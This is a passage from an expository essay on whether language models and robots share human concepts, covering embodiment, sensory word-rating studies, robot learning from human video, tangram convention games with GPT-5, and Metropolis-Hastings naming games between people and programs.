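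The most informative test of overlap between a person and a machine would be to translate the machine's state for "the kettle is hot" into the corresponding pattern of brain activity, produce that pattern in a person, and see whether she pulled her hand back. Nobody can do this. Researchers can overwrite a language model's activations freely, but with people they can usually only change what someone sees or hears and record what follows. The evidence from people therefore consists mostly of correlations between brain activity and what they say and do.

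## What language conveys of a world known through the body

Nearly everything the chatbot can say about heat comes from people who have felt it. Nobody can yet compare its activations with the woman's brain activity closely enough to find out what was lost when heat was described in words, but researchers can put the same questions to people and models and compare the answers. Part of the argument about embodiment can therefore be tested, including how much of a human concept a system can recover from text alone and what pictures, movement or a body add.

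### The octopus and the bear

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a sceptical answer in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who message each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything the messages are about, but it is good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict each islander's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers one of them in the other's place.

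The octopus can manage small talk. When the islander describes a catapult she has built for throwing coconuts, the octopus can reply that it sounds like a great idea, and she will read more meaning into the reply than the octopus put there. But if a bear attacks and she begs for advice on defending herself with only a couple of sticks, Bender and Koller think the octopus would be useless, because it can't connect the words "bear" and "stick" with bears and sticks. It also couldn't pick a coconut out of a row of objects.

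Part of this argument is philosophical. Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and argue that a learner who has only the words can't discover that relation. Externalists about reference disagree, and no test of behaviour would settle the matter. But the prediction that such a learner couldn't help someone being attacked by a bear can be tested, and it has held up poorly. In an appendix, Bender and Koller typed a plea for help with a bear into GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got nonsense back, but today's chatbots give sensible advice.

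The octopus, however, had read the messages of only two people, who had presumably never discussed bears. A language model has been trained on thousands of people's accounts of meeting one. Its success shows that text can carry much more practical knowledge than the story suggests, provided that somebody has written it down. It is weaker evidence on whether a system could advise on an object that nobody has described.

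The coconut is harder to test, because no one can show anything to a system that takes only text. Researchers can still ask it how people experience coconuts.

### Rating four thousand words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had four language models rate about 4,400 English words on 18 scales that people had already used. Seven scales cover qualities such as whether a word stands for something good or bad, how exciting it is and how easy it is to picture. Six measure how much people experience the thing through each sense, including sensation inside the body. The other five measure how much people experience it by moving their hands and arms, feet and legs, mouth, head or torso. Of the models, all from 2023, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini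 were also trained on images.

Xu and colleagues gave the models almost the same instructions as the people. When asked "to what extent do you experience" something, the models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers changed "you" to "human beings". The study therefore measures how well a model can predict what people report about their experience. A model might do this well without having the experience itself, just as a zoologist might do well on a similar questionnaire about bats.

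Here are some of the rank correlations with people's average ratings, most of which Xu and colleagues reported in an early version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023):

| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Easy to picture | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experienced by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experienced through feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |
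| Median of the seven general scales | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median of the eleven sensory and movement scales | 0.35 | 0.57 |

People disagree about such ratings too, so Xu and colleagues also checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. They found no sign of a shortfall in 16 of the 28 comparisons on the general scales, 4 of the 24 on the sensory scales, and 2 of the 20 on the movement scales. All six of those sensory and movement comparisons involved GPT-4. Sample size can't explain why shortfalls turned up more often on these scales, because they had far fewer pairs of people to compare, which makes a shortfall harder to detect. The pattern also held when the researchers accounted for how concrete each word was.

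Comparing the distances between words gave slightly different results. The two OpenAI models matched people almost as well on the sensory scales as on the general ones, but much less well on the movement scales. The Google models matched people about equally badly on the sensory and movement scales.

GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales that correlate most strongly with sight in people's ratings, such as how easy something is to picture and how much people experience it by touch. The strength of that correlation accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM. Xu and colleagues suggest that learning from pictures can teach a model something about the other senses. This is plausible, since a photograph of a kettle shows where to hold it.

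However, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in many ways that OpenAI has not disclosed, and other models fit the explanation poorly. Xu and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-V3, a more recent model trained only on text, performs about as well as GPT-4 on these ratings. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that GPT-4 gave more human-like ratings than GPT-4o, a later model that handles sound as well as pictures. Every model in that study was still further from people than people were from each other. Pictures may well help, but a comparison between commercial products can't isolate their effect.

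### Whether the knowledge was already there

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the models' trouble with movement. People may seldom describe their movements, which leaves a model little to learn from, or concepts of movement may depend on having moved. Both explanations are plausible for pouring from a kettle. Recipe writers tell readers to pour in the boiling water without describing how the wrist moves, and readers know how to do it from using their own wrists.

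Training a model on people's ratings helps separate the two explanations. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on a separate set of 1,572. Before training, its ratings of how much people experience things by sight correlated at −0.08 with people's, even though it can process pictures. After training, the correlation between its layout of the words and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

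This training gave the model no body and no direct information about the test words. The model must already have had much of the relevant information, or been able to infer it, but not used it to produce human-like ratings. So a good part of the original shortfall wasn't due to a lack of bodily experience.

A second version of the model learned from Dutch ratings that covered only the senses. Its layout of English words on the movement scales also improved, with the match rising from 0.11 to 0.35. People tend to touch the things they handle, so a model that learns which things people touch also learns something about which things they use their hands for. The match was still weak, though, and the model trained on English ratings of movement did much better.

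Wu and colleagues also trained a version on questions and answers about the senses instead of ratings. It improved far less, and on five of the eleven scales it did no better than the original model. This suggests that the versions trained on ratings mostly learned how people use a rating scale. If a chatbot learned to give "kettle" a 4 for touch but its advice about kettles stayed the same, the woman would benefit little.

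### Why the answer depends on the question

Models do much better when asked to compare sensations. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), researchers asked GPT models how similar pairs of stimuli were in pitch, loudness, colour, taste, timbre and the sound of consonants. The models' answers correlated with people's in all six. The researchers used the colour judgements to reconstruct the colour wheel, and the pitch judgements to reconstruct the spiral on which notes an octave apart lie close together. They treat the results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains, since a better learner might extract more.

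The models received colours as hex codes, which specify how much red, green and blue a screen should mix. Similar colours often have similar codes, so a model could work out some of the structure by arithmetic, without using what people have said about colours. The result is still informative because the model has to relate the codes to what people see, but the woman describes her kettle in words, not codes.

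Other researchers use the odd-one-out task, which involves choosing which of three objects is least like the other two. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) describes the human data, which come from 12,340 people who did the task with pictures. A model can do the task with embeddings by calculating the similarity of each pair and rejecting the object that isn't in the most similar pair. The human-like organisation of objects that Ramidi and Scharp report comes from this task. Du and colleagues (2025) collected AI models' choices and inferred the dimensions that would explain them.

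A system can do well on this task even if it lacks a lot of information about the objects. Given a kettle, a teapot and a goose, it will reject the goose even if it has no information about heat. Heat matters only for trios such as a kettle, a radiator and a bucket, and most trios drawn at random from a large collection will contain objects so different that broad categories are enough to separate them. Broad categories don't help the system judge how much people experience a kettle with their hands, because that question isolates a single aspect.

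The task matters for newer models too. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They used abstract words such as "justice" because people often explain these through feelings, bodily experiences and social situations. In one experiment, they gave each model 293 nouns and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for every noun. A second model sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social life, and associations between words.

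Chlapanis and colleagues then checked whether the models used each category for the same words as people did. The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.37, whereas they estimated that two separate groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In a second experiment, with different words and categories, the figures were 0.33 and 0.91. All the models produced more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. They mentioned the senses and movement about as often as people did, but for different words. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and the models resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

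The same models did well at rating 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, touch, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people, and larger models did better. Chlapanis and colleagues also found features inside one family of models that responded to sensory and social content. Strengthening these features made the models mention more sensory and social properties. The researchers conclude that models have this information but don't draw on it as people do when they answer freely.

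The figure of 0.97 exaggerates how unusual the models are, because it compares one group's average with another's. A single person who listed four properties per word would match the average much less closely. Developers also train chatbots to be informative, which may push them towards dictionary-like answers. Neither point explains why so many different models differ from people in the same way.

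The weakness in free answers matters more for shared understanding than the success with ratings, because nobody in a conversation asks the chatbot to give the word "danger" a score out of seven for emotion. If the woman says her grandmother's kitchen felt dangerous, she needs the chatbot to think of a frightened child without being prompted, but it may think of hazards and risk assessments instead.

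*Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) found that GPT models rated the familiarity of metaphors about the mind much as people do, but matched human ratings only moderately well for physical metaphors. When the models rated how easily a metaphor calls up an image, they made their largest errors on the most vivid metaphors.

### Learning about colour without seeing it

People born blind also learn about some things mainly from what others say. Colour is the clearest case, because nobody can touch, smell or taste it. According to *Consensus Paper*, blind people know which colours are similar and that colours form a circle.

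Blind people don't always use this knowledge as sighted people do. In a study that *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites, most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables very accurately, though a few did not. But they did not use colour when sorting the fruits and vegetables into groups. This resembles what Chlapanis and colleagues found in language models, which can rate words for emotion but mention emotion less often than people do. Ignoring colour is hardly a failing in the blind participants, since they can't use it to find a ripe tomato.

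Blind people can infer some colours as well as remember them. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and of artefacts whose colour has a function, such as stop signs, than about the colours of other artefacts. Someone who knows what a stop sign is for can infer that all stop signs should be the same colour, but can't work out the colour of a particular mug in this way.

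Language seems to convey even some of the stranger associations of colour. Sighted people tend to judge that red is heavier than yellow. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) reports that people blind from early in life agreed, but less strongly. Perhaps the association comes partly from language and partly from sight.

These results support the idea that language can make up for a missing sense, at least well enough for conversation, but only for someone who has other senses. A woman blind from birth has still felt that one surface is rough and another warm, so she can think of colour as another way surfaces differ. A system that has only text must learn about roughness and warmth indirectly too, with nothing more familiar to compare them to. It also needs far more language. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would take 20,000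 years to read GPT-3's training text, whereas blind people learn about colour from ordinary conversation and reading.

*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains that in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision responds to language. This also complicates the comparison, because a blind person's brain differs from a sighted person's in more than its lack of visual input, and it may be unusually well equipped to learn from words.

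### Robots that learn from people's hands

Robots have bodies, though usually with only two fingers. If having a body brings a machine's concepts closer to ours, robots should learn more easily than chatbots from what people do. Researchers can now test a version of this prediction with vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and produce movements.

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, worked with such a model from the company Physical Intelligence. They recorded about 14 hours of people doing chores with cameras on their heads and wrists, and converted their hand movements into the format the robots use for arm movements. They then trained the model on these recordings and on recordings of robots doing similar chores, and tested it on skills that appeared only in the human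 recordings. In one task, the robot recordings showed eggs being put into cartons, while the human recordings showed people sorting the eggs by colour.

| Task | Robot recordings only | With human recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying spices in an unfamiliar home (success rate) | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in an unfamiliar home (success rate) | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing new kinds of object from a table (score) | 53% | 63% |
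| Sorting eggs by colour (accuracy) | 57% | 78% |

Kareer and colleagues repeated the tests with versions of the model that had already been trained on data that varied to different degrees in tasks, places and robots. The human recordings did not help versions trained with little or no variety, but they substantially improved those trained with a lot. Recordings from other types of robot increased the benefit further.

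In the inexperienced versions, the model's activations for people and robots formed separate clusters. The clusters came to overlap as the variety of robot experience grew, and Kareer and colleagues conclude that the model had developed representations that don't depend on whose body is acting. These would be a physical counterpart to the agent-neutral models that Pezzulo and Knoblich's group attributes to two people carrying a sofa.

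The evidence for overlap comes from t-SNE, a method that reduces thousands of dimensions to a flat picture and can distort distances, so it needs to be confirmed with a proper measure. The researchers also made the task easier by using the same format for the position and direction of human hands and robot arms. They left out the opening and closing of the hand, which is hard to judge from video, so the model learned gripping only from robot data. On the task where they made the comparison, recordings of a different type of robot arm helped in much the same way as recordings of people, so the model may be treating people as another type of robot.

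Other work suggests that a robot benefits from video of people even before it moves. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) describes a visual system trained on first-person video of people's activities. Robots that used it succeeded over 20% more often than robots whose visual system was trained from scratch. According to the survey, robots will probably learn manual skills mainly from human video, with a small amount of robot data to connect the human body with the robot's.

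*Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether a robot model connects what it perceives with what a body does. The method uses many recorded episodes, each with a picture, an instruction and the path of the robot's arm. It measures nearest-neighbour overlap, which is how often the episodes that the model treats as similar in picture and words also have similar arm movements. A model that scored well might place lifting a kettle near lifting a watering can, because an arm moves in much the same way for both. The paper hypothesises that more capable models will have more overlap. However, even a perfect score would only show a match with the robot's arm movements, whereas the woman can also feel through her arm how full the kettle is.

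### Missing data or missing action

The robot recordings came from people who steered the robots by remote control, and the model learned to imitate them. It did not learn by trial and error, for example by breaking an egg and then adjusting its grip. Kareer and colleagues' results therefore show the value of varied data about action, which a system can have without ever acting on its own.

The same is true of the other improvements. GPT-4o-mini produced more human-like ratings of touch and movement after it was given a few thousand ratings, and DeepSeek-V3 apparently caught up with GPT-4 through training on text. If the models' original shortfall had come entirely from never having acted, these improvements should not have occurred. Most of what these experiments measure is probably missing from models because people rarely write about it, or because a model that has the information doesn't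 use it.

Text best conveys what people have reason to compare, judge or argue about. It can teach a system which colours are close, which objects belong together and which words stand for something bad. It conveys less about how much an experience involves the feet or the torso, since people rarely need to mention this to others with similar bodies. Models trained on text also seem to misjudge when feelings are relevant. This is a problem of emphasis as much as of knowledge, and larger models haven't fixed it.

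But the experiments favour missing data as an explanation. A questionnaire captures only what people can report about their experience, and a video captures only what a camera can record, though a system can learn to copy either. If acting taught people something they could neither report nor show, the woman's ratings wouldn't contain it, and a model could match her ratings perfectly without having it.

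A better test would give two robots the same recordings and then let only one of them practise with real kettles. Researchers could ask both to predict when the woman would find a kettle too full to lift with one hand, or too hot to move, in situations that the recordings didn't cover. If the robot that had practised did better than both the other robot and a third that had studied recordings of the practice, then it would have learned something about her by acting that it could not have learned from the data.

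## What joint behaviour between people and machines shows

Most of the evidence so far comes from questioning or recording people and machines separately. But the woman and the chatbot have to understand each other during a conversation, where either can object, ask again or reuse a phrase that worked before. Two parties who start with different concepts might be able to compensate for the differences as they talk. If so, they should do better on a joint task, and psychologists have had a good way of testing this since the 1960s.

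### Settling on a name

The psycholinguist Herbert Clark used the term common ground for what conversational partners take each other to know and accept. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how partners add to it. One proposes a description, and the other shows whether they have understood it, perhaps by saying "got it". They continue until they have enough evidence of understanding for their purposes, which is a lot in air traffic control and very little in a checkout queue. They also try to keep their combined effort low, so one partner may work harder to make things easier for the other.

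Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022), in *Interactive Inference*, simulated this unequal effort without words. Two active-inference agents in a maze had to press the same one of two buttons, and only one agent knew which. That agent tended to take a five-step route round the edge instead of a three-step route through the middle. The longer route revealed the agent's choice almost at once, while the shorter one revealed it only at the last step.

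The usual test with words is the tangram reference game. Tangrams are silhouettes made from a few simple shapes, and they often vaguely resemble something but have no agreed name. One player, the director, describes a figure, and the other, the matcher, picks it out of a set. Over several rounds, "someone skating with one leg stuck out behind" might shrink to "the skater", while another pair might call the same figure "the waiter". Susan Brennan and Clark called such an agreement a conceptual pact, because the partners temporarily agree to see the figure in a certain way. Other researchers call it a convention.

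Zeng and colleagues used photographs of baskets instead of tangrams. By the third round, one pair of people was calling a basket "scary rodent", a name they had both contributed to. Another director referred to "the one we worked hard on last time", which wouldn't help anyone who hadn't been there.

### People and GPT-5 at the same game

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, analysed games in which 109 students each played with either another student or GPT-5. They set GPT-5 to low reasoning effort, which limits how much it works through a problem before answering. Each pair saw a grid of 10 human-like tangrams and played 50 rounds, swapping roles each round. Each figure came up once in every block of 10 rounds. After each round, both players saw which figure the director had meant and which the matcher had chosen. Nobody told the students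 whether their partner was a person. Jones and colleagues also had copies of GPT-5 play with each other.

| Pair | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy by the end | Words per description by the end | Descriptions that were analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 | 68% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 | 5% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 | 24% |

The students mostly compared the figures to things such as an ice skater, and cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6. Pairs of GPT-5 copies used geometry, or a mixture of geometry and analogy, and hardly shortened theirs, but they still overtook the students on accuracy. Pairs of one student and one GPT-5 copy also improved, but their final accuracy was well below where two students typically began.

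Jones and colleagues also measured how far a pair reused its words. For each figure, they divided the number of words that two successive descriptions shared by the number of different words across both. The score for human pairs rose from about 0.23 to 0.43. Mixed pairs reached only about 0.3, while AI pairs finished at about twice the human level. However, the measure puts human pairs at a disadvantage because it penalises shortening, which is how a convention forms. If a pair shortens "leaping dancer with one arm raised" to "leaping dancer", it keeps two words out of six and scores 0.33. A pair that repeats a 56-word description but replaces six of the words scores about 0.8.

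### Why the mixed pairs fell behind

One possible explanation is that producing words takes GPT-5 no effort, whereas a student has to type each one and so has a reason to find a shorter name. Students also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other, which would have slowed any shortening.

A second explanation is that GPT-5 didn't build on what had worked. Directors generally reused more of a description if it had succeeded last time than if it had failed. The exception was GPT-5 directing a person, where success made no detectable difference. If the woman understands "the dented one by the window" and the chatbot then calls the same kettle something else, she has to work out again which kettle it means.

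The third possibility is that people and GPT-5 see different things in the figures. A name that seems obvious to one may then be a poor name for the other, however often they repeat it.

Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 142 people, to separate these explanations. Some played with another person, some with GPT-5 as before, and some with a version of GPT-5 instructed to use analogies, keep its descriptions short and shorten them further as the game went on. In this last group, messages were about as short as those between people, and just over half were analogies. Mixed pairs were slightly more accurate with the new instructions than with the old ones, but they were still clearly less accurate than human pairs and reused words clearly less.

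This rules out long messages as the main cause of the gap. It also counts against the second explanation, because the gap remained even though GPT-5 now reused more of a description after a success. This second point is weaker evidence because Jones and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis in advance. They conclude that partners need to start with a shared way of interpreting the figures, and that the ability to form conventions belongs to a pair and not to an individual.

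The conclusion is reasonable, but the researchers reached it by elimination and didn't measure how anyone saw the figures. The starting scores also fit it poorly. In the first experiment, mixed pairs started at 54% and AI pairs at 56%. If the trouble were simply that GPT-5 saw the figures differently from people, two copies of GPT-5 should have started well ahead. Instead, they learned much faster from the feedback.

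Memory may account for some of that. A language model has access to every word of the conversation, so a GPT-5 matcher that gets nearly the same 56-word description again can find the earlier round and choose the figure that was right then, hardly needing to look at it. A person can't remember ten such descriptions.

Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, tested how machines interpret people's descriptions without any learning between rounds. Six vision-language models, which score how well a text fits a picture, had to pick out each of 12 tangrams from the first message that human directors had written about it. The models were right 15% to 39% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% for people and 8% for guessing. A program with no learned model of vision did as well as the best of the six. It looked up the description in an image search and used older techniques to compare the outlines in the images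 with the tangrams.

This fits the idea that machines see the figures differently from people, although these models are much simpler than GPT-5. The difference is only partial. On a larger collection of over a thousand tangrams, the two models Bingham tested did worse on the figures that people find hard to name. The relationship was weak, but stronger for the larger model.

### Whether AI pairs form conventions at all

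Jones and colleagues' AI pairs seem to have settled on stable descriptions, but Zeng and colleagues' AI pairs did not. Zeng and colleagues asked a director to get a matcher to put 12 baskets in order, and the two could exchange as many messages as they liked. The partners kept the same roles for all four rounds. The researchers tested every combination of people and AI in the two roles, using GPT-5.2 with its reasoning switched off so that it would answer at conversational speed.

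Human pairs improved their accuracy from 80% to over 90%. AI pairs started at 92% and fell to 77%. They used about three times as many words as people in the first round and didn't use fewer in later rounds. When a person directed GPT-5, the pair's accuracy started lowest of all and didn't improve. When GPT-5 directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and dropped by about 15 percentage points a round.

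Some of these failures had little to do with meaning. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or appeared to lose track of which one it was supposed to describe, so its partner could have understood every word and still put the wrong basket in the slot.

Zeng and colleagues also ran a few AI pairs with more reasoning, at most twice per setting. The steady decline largely disappeared. With high reasoning effort, for instance, accuracy started at 92%, dipped to 83% and ended at 100%. They see no sign of common ground in these runs, since accuracy didn't rise from round to round. But a pair that gets 11 of 12 baskets right in the first round can improve by only one, so accuracy can't show whether the pair built common ground.

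In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested whether partners reuse each other's words because of their shared history. If they do, strangers describing the same figure should have fewer words in common. The researchers therefore compared real pairs with artificial ones, made by combining one player's side of a round with a player's side from a different game, matched for the figure and the stage of the game. Among people, shared wording was far more common between real partners than between strangers. Among GPT-5 players, about 98% of turns contained shared wording in both real and artificial pairs.

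GPT-5 pairs identified the right figure in 95% of rounds by describing each figure in enough detail that anyone could have found it. Their turns averaged 59 words or word fragments, compared with 7 for people. Human pairs needed about five turns per figure early on and two later, while GPT-5 pairs needed about two throughout.

This doesn't quite rule out that GPT-5 formed agreements with its partner. When nearly every long turn contains some shared wording, the measure can't show whether partners share more than strangers. The AI pairs also had little opportunity to form agreements, because their games ended as soon as one of them gave away the answer. They referred to each piece fewer than twice on average, compared with about four times for people. Still, the study shows that high accuracy and similar wording can both come from a common style. Jones and colleagues' AI pairs must have learned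 something from their games to get from 56% to 99%, but their similar wording is poor evidence of what they learned.

### Training a model to be brief with people

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) got conventions that worked with people by discouraging extra words in training. One copy of Gemma 3, an openly available model, wrote four descriptions of the same picture, and another copy guessed the picture from each. Training then favoured the shortest description that had led to a correct guess over longer or unsuccessful ones.

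The trained model then directed games with human matchers, using pictures it hadn't seen in training. With photographs, its messages became 41% shorter over a game while success rose by 16%. With tangrams, they became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the fourth repetition of a picture, people also answered much faster than they did with a model that didn't adapt. Rewarding success alone made messages slightly longer over a game, and rewarding brevity alone made them short but harder to understand.

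So brevity does matter, even though instructions to be brief weren't enough to close the gap for GPT-5. However, the untrained model couldn't write distinct descriptions of different tangrams, so Vaduguru and colleagues first adapted the part that processes pictures, using descriptions that people had written. This may have given the model some of the human way of seeing the figures, which Jones and colleagues think GPT-5 lacked. The model also learned to produce names that people could follow, but it was always the director, so nobody tested whether it could follow names that people produced.

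The newest models in all these experiments date from late 2025, and developers have released far more capable ones since. Better models may well keep track of the baskets, but it is less clear that they would see a skater where a person does.

### Agreeing on a name from two private models

A reference game shows whether two partners agree but doesn't specify what either one computes. The Metropolis–Hastings naming game specifies each agent's computation exactly, and it lets two agents pool what they know by exchanging only names.

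Suppose the woman and the kitchen robot are making up a name for a kettle. She sees some steam, x_W, and the robot reads a thermometer, x_R. Each sorts the kettle into a private category, c_W or c_R. Their models are connected only by the name, s:

p(s, c_W, c_R, x_W, x_R) = p(s) × p(c_W | s) p(x_W | c_W) × p(c_R | s) p(x_R | c_R)

The name works here as a latent variable that explains why her categories go together with the robot's.

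In each turn, both attend to the same kettle. If the woman is speaking, she proposes a name, s\*, at random, with probabilities that depend on how well each name fits her own category. The robot compares s\* with the name it is currently using, s, and accepts the new one with probability

r = min(1, p(c_R | s\*) / p(c_R | s))

It therefore always accepts a name that fits its own category at least as well as the old one, and sometimes one that fits less well. Both then update their own models and swap roles.

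To see why this pools their knowledge, suppose the only names are "dax" and "wug", and they are equally common. The woman's category favours "dax" by four to one, and the robot's favours "wug" by two to one, so their combined evidence favours "dax" by two to one. Suppose also that she is always the speaker and neither model changes. When the robot is using "wug", she proposes "dax" 80% of the time and the robot accepts half of those proposals, so it switches 40% of the time. When it is using "dax", she proposes "wug" 20% of the time and the robot always accepts. The robot is therefore twice as likely to switch away from "wug" as from "dax", so in the long run it uses "dax" two-thirds of the time, which matches the two-to-one combined evidence.

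A robot that accepted every name the woman proposed would use "dax" 80% of the time, reflecting only her opinion, while one that ignored her would use it a third of the time. The acceptance rule produces a rate between the two because her evidence has already influenced what she proposes, so the robot only has to add its own. *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models* (2022) proves that the game as a whole is equivalent to the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method of sampling from a probability distribution. The game requires both agents to attend to the same thing, but nobody has to tell them who was right, so it resembles the way infants learn most words more closely than a game with feedback does.

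Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game*, found that the Metropolis-Hastings rule predicted better than four alternatives when people would accept each other's names. Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, then replaced one of the people with a program. The pair had to sort 10 notched circles into categories A, B and C. The person could see only each circle's lightness, size and notch direction, while the program received only its lightness and colour. Neither could sort the circles reliably alone.

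Each of the 69 participants took part in 200 naming turns. For some, the program followed the acceptance rule, while for others it accepted or rejected every name they proposed. Okumura and colleagues compared the program's final names with the ones that a model with both partners' information would use, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It scored 0.77 with the rule, 0.72 when it accepted everything and 0.47 when it rejected everything. The rule was clearly better than rejecting everything, but its small lead over accepting everything could be chance. (In the first version of the paper, Okumura and colleagues reported that lead as significant, but it didn't survive the stricter tests in their revision.)

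People's decisions also roughly followed the rule. The best-fitting line puts their acceptance rate at about 20% for names whose probability of acceptance under the rule was 0%, and about 85% for names where it was 100%.

The accuracy of the program's names differed between conditions, but its private categories ended up about equally accurate in all three. The interaction combined the two partners' knowledge in the names they used and made little difference to the program's private model. Two parties can therefore coordinate on a sign that reflects what both know while their other latent variables stay different. This task was much easier than the tangram game, because there were only three possible names and researchers had built the program for it. But it shows that a person and a machine with different senses can work out shared names.

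### What success would prove

If the woman and the robot became as good at such games as two people, someone might still suspect that the robot's success had nothing to do with a model like hers. The best-known form of this suspicion comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which describes an imaginary machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It would talk as intelligently as its programmers, but Block thought it would have no intelligence of its own.

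If this machine is possible, no finite amount of good conversation can prove that a speaker has a model of anything. On the interpretive view, the machine's replies might still count as understanding. But anyone who wants to infer overlapping models from behaviour has to account for this possibility.

Nobody could build Block's lookup-table machine. In Jones and colleagues' game, if the 10 figures can come in any order within each block, there are about 6 × 10³² possible orders over five blocks. The table would need entries for all of them, even before counting what the players might type. But Block was right that behaviour doesn't logically guarantee intelligence, and he didn't claim that the machine was practical.

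A good way to choose between explanations of joint behaviour is to test whether success transfers to new cases. Suppose a woman and a robot have named 10 kettles, calling one "the sulky one" because of its drooping spout. She then puts out 10 new kettles and asks for the one that looks even sulkier. If the robot has only stored which name goes with which kettle, it has to guess, and will be right 10% of the time. If it has learned what she means by "sulky", it might be right 80% of the time. One success then favours the second explanation by eight to one, and three in a row favour it by 512 to one.

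Block's machine would also pass this test, since its table covers the new kettles. But its programmer would have had to work out in advance what the woman would call sulky, which would require a model much like hers, so the overlap would be between the woman and the programmer.

Testing for transfer is more useful for ruling out ordinary kinds of lookup, such as a GPT-5 matcher recognising a 56-word description from the previous block. Repeating the same 10 figures can't distinguish that recognition from a shared way of seeing them. Vaduguru and colleagues' model did transfer its skill to new pictures, so it had learned more than a list of names. But the skill it transferred was making good names, and each game still repeated the same four pictures. Nobody tested whether the model and its partner would apply one of their names to the same new picture.

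Even perfect transfer would show only that the two models make the same predictions across the range of situations tested. The robot might have learned that "sulky" means having a low spout, and agree with the woman until they came across a kettle with a low spout and a cheerful lid. Testing more varied new cases leaves less room for such differences. But two models can agree on every case and still use latent variables that can't be translated into each other, as with the two stickers. Okumura and colleagues' pairs likewise shared names without sharing private categories.

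### What failure proves

When a pair fails at a task, that doesn't prove their models differ, because partners can fail for many other reasons. One partner may lose its place in a sequence, as GPT-5.2 did with the baskets. A person may also stop trying. Zeng and colleagues saw human matchers ask their AI directors questions, apparently decide that the director couldn't do the task, and give up.

Jones and colleagues' design addresses some of these alternatives. People did well with people, and GPT-5 did well with GPT-5, so neither lacked the basic ability to play. The trouble must come from pairing the two. They could differ in how they see the figures, but also in memory or in what they expect a partner to do.

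Mismatches can also occur between machines. Zeng and colleagues also paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. These mixed pairs did worse than two copies of GPT-5.2, and both arrangements with Gemini ended at 50%. With one or two runs each, the exact figures mean little. But if the results hold up, machines don't share a way of seeing baskets that differs from the human way, and two chatbots may understand each other no better than either understands a person.

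The choice of task also limits what we can conclude from failure. Researchers use tangrams because the shapes have no ready-made names, so the partners have to agree on descriptions almost from scratch. "Kettle" and "handle" already have settled uses, which a language model has learned from many examples. Poor results with tangrams are therefore weak evidence that the woman and the chatbot will misunderstand each other about a hot kettle. The results are more relevant when she tries to explain what was odd about the light in her grandmother's kitchen.

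A failure is most informative when it follows a run of successes. Suppose a robot has correctly fetched every kettle a woman calls sulky, and then brings one with a low spout that she considers cheerful. She learns where its category differs from hers and can tell it so. A low average score over 50 rounds would not give her anything so specific to correct.

She might not notice a low average either. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, 59% of the people who played with the version of GPT-5 that wrote like a person believed it was one, even though those pairs did clearly worse than pairs of humans. A partner's style can evidently make a conversation feel normal when the two don't understand each other very well, so the woman could judge the robot's understanding better by checking which kettle it brings than by how the conversation feels.

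## How much overlap is enough, and whether more can be built

It would be unfair to expect the chatbot to match the woman more closely than other people do. People's concepts also differ from one another's, and by more than most people think.

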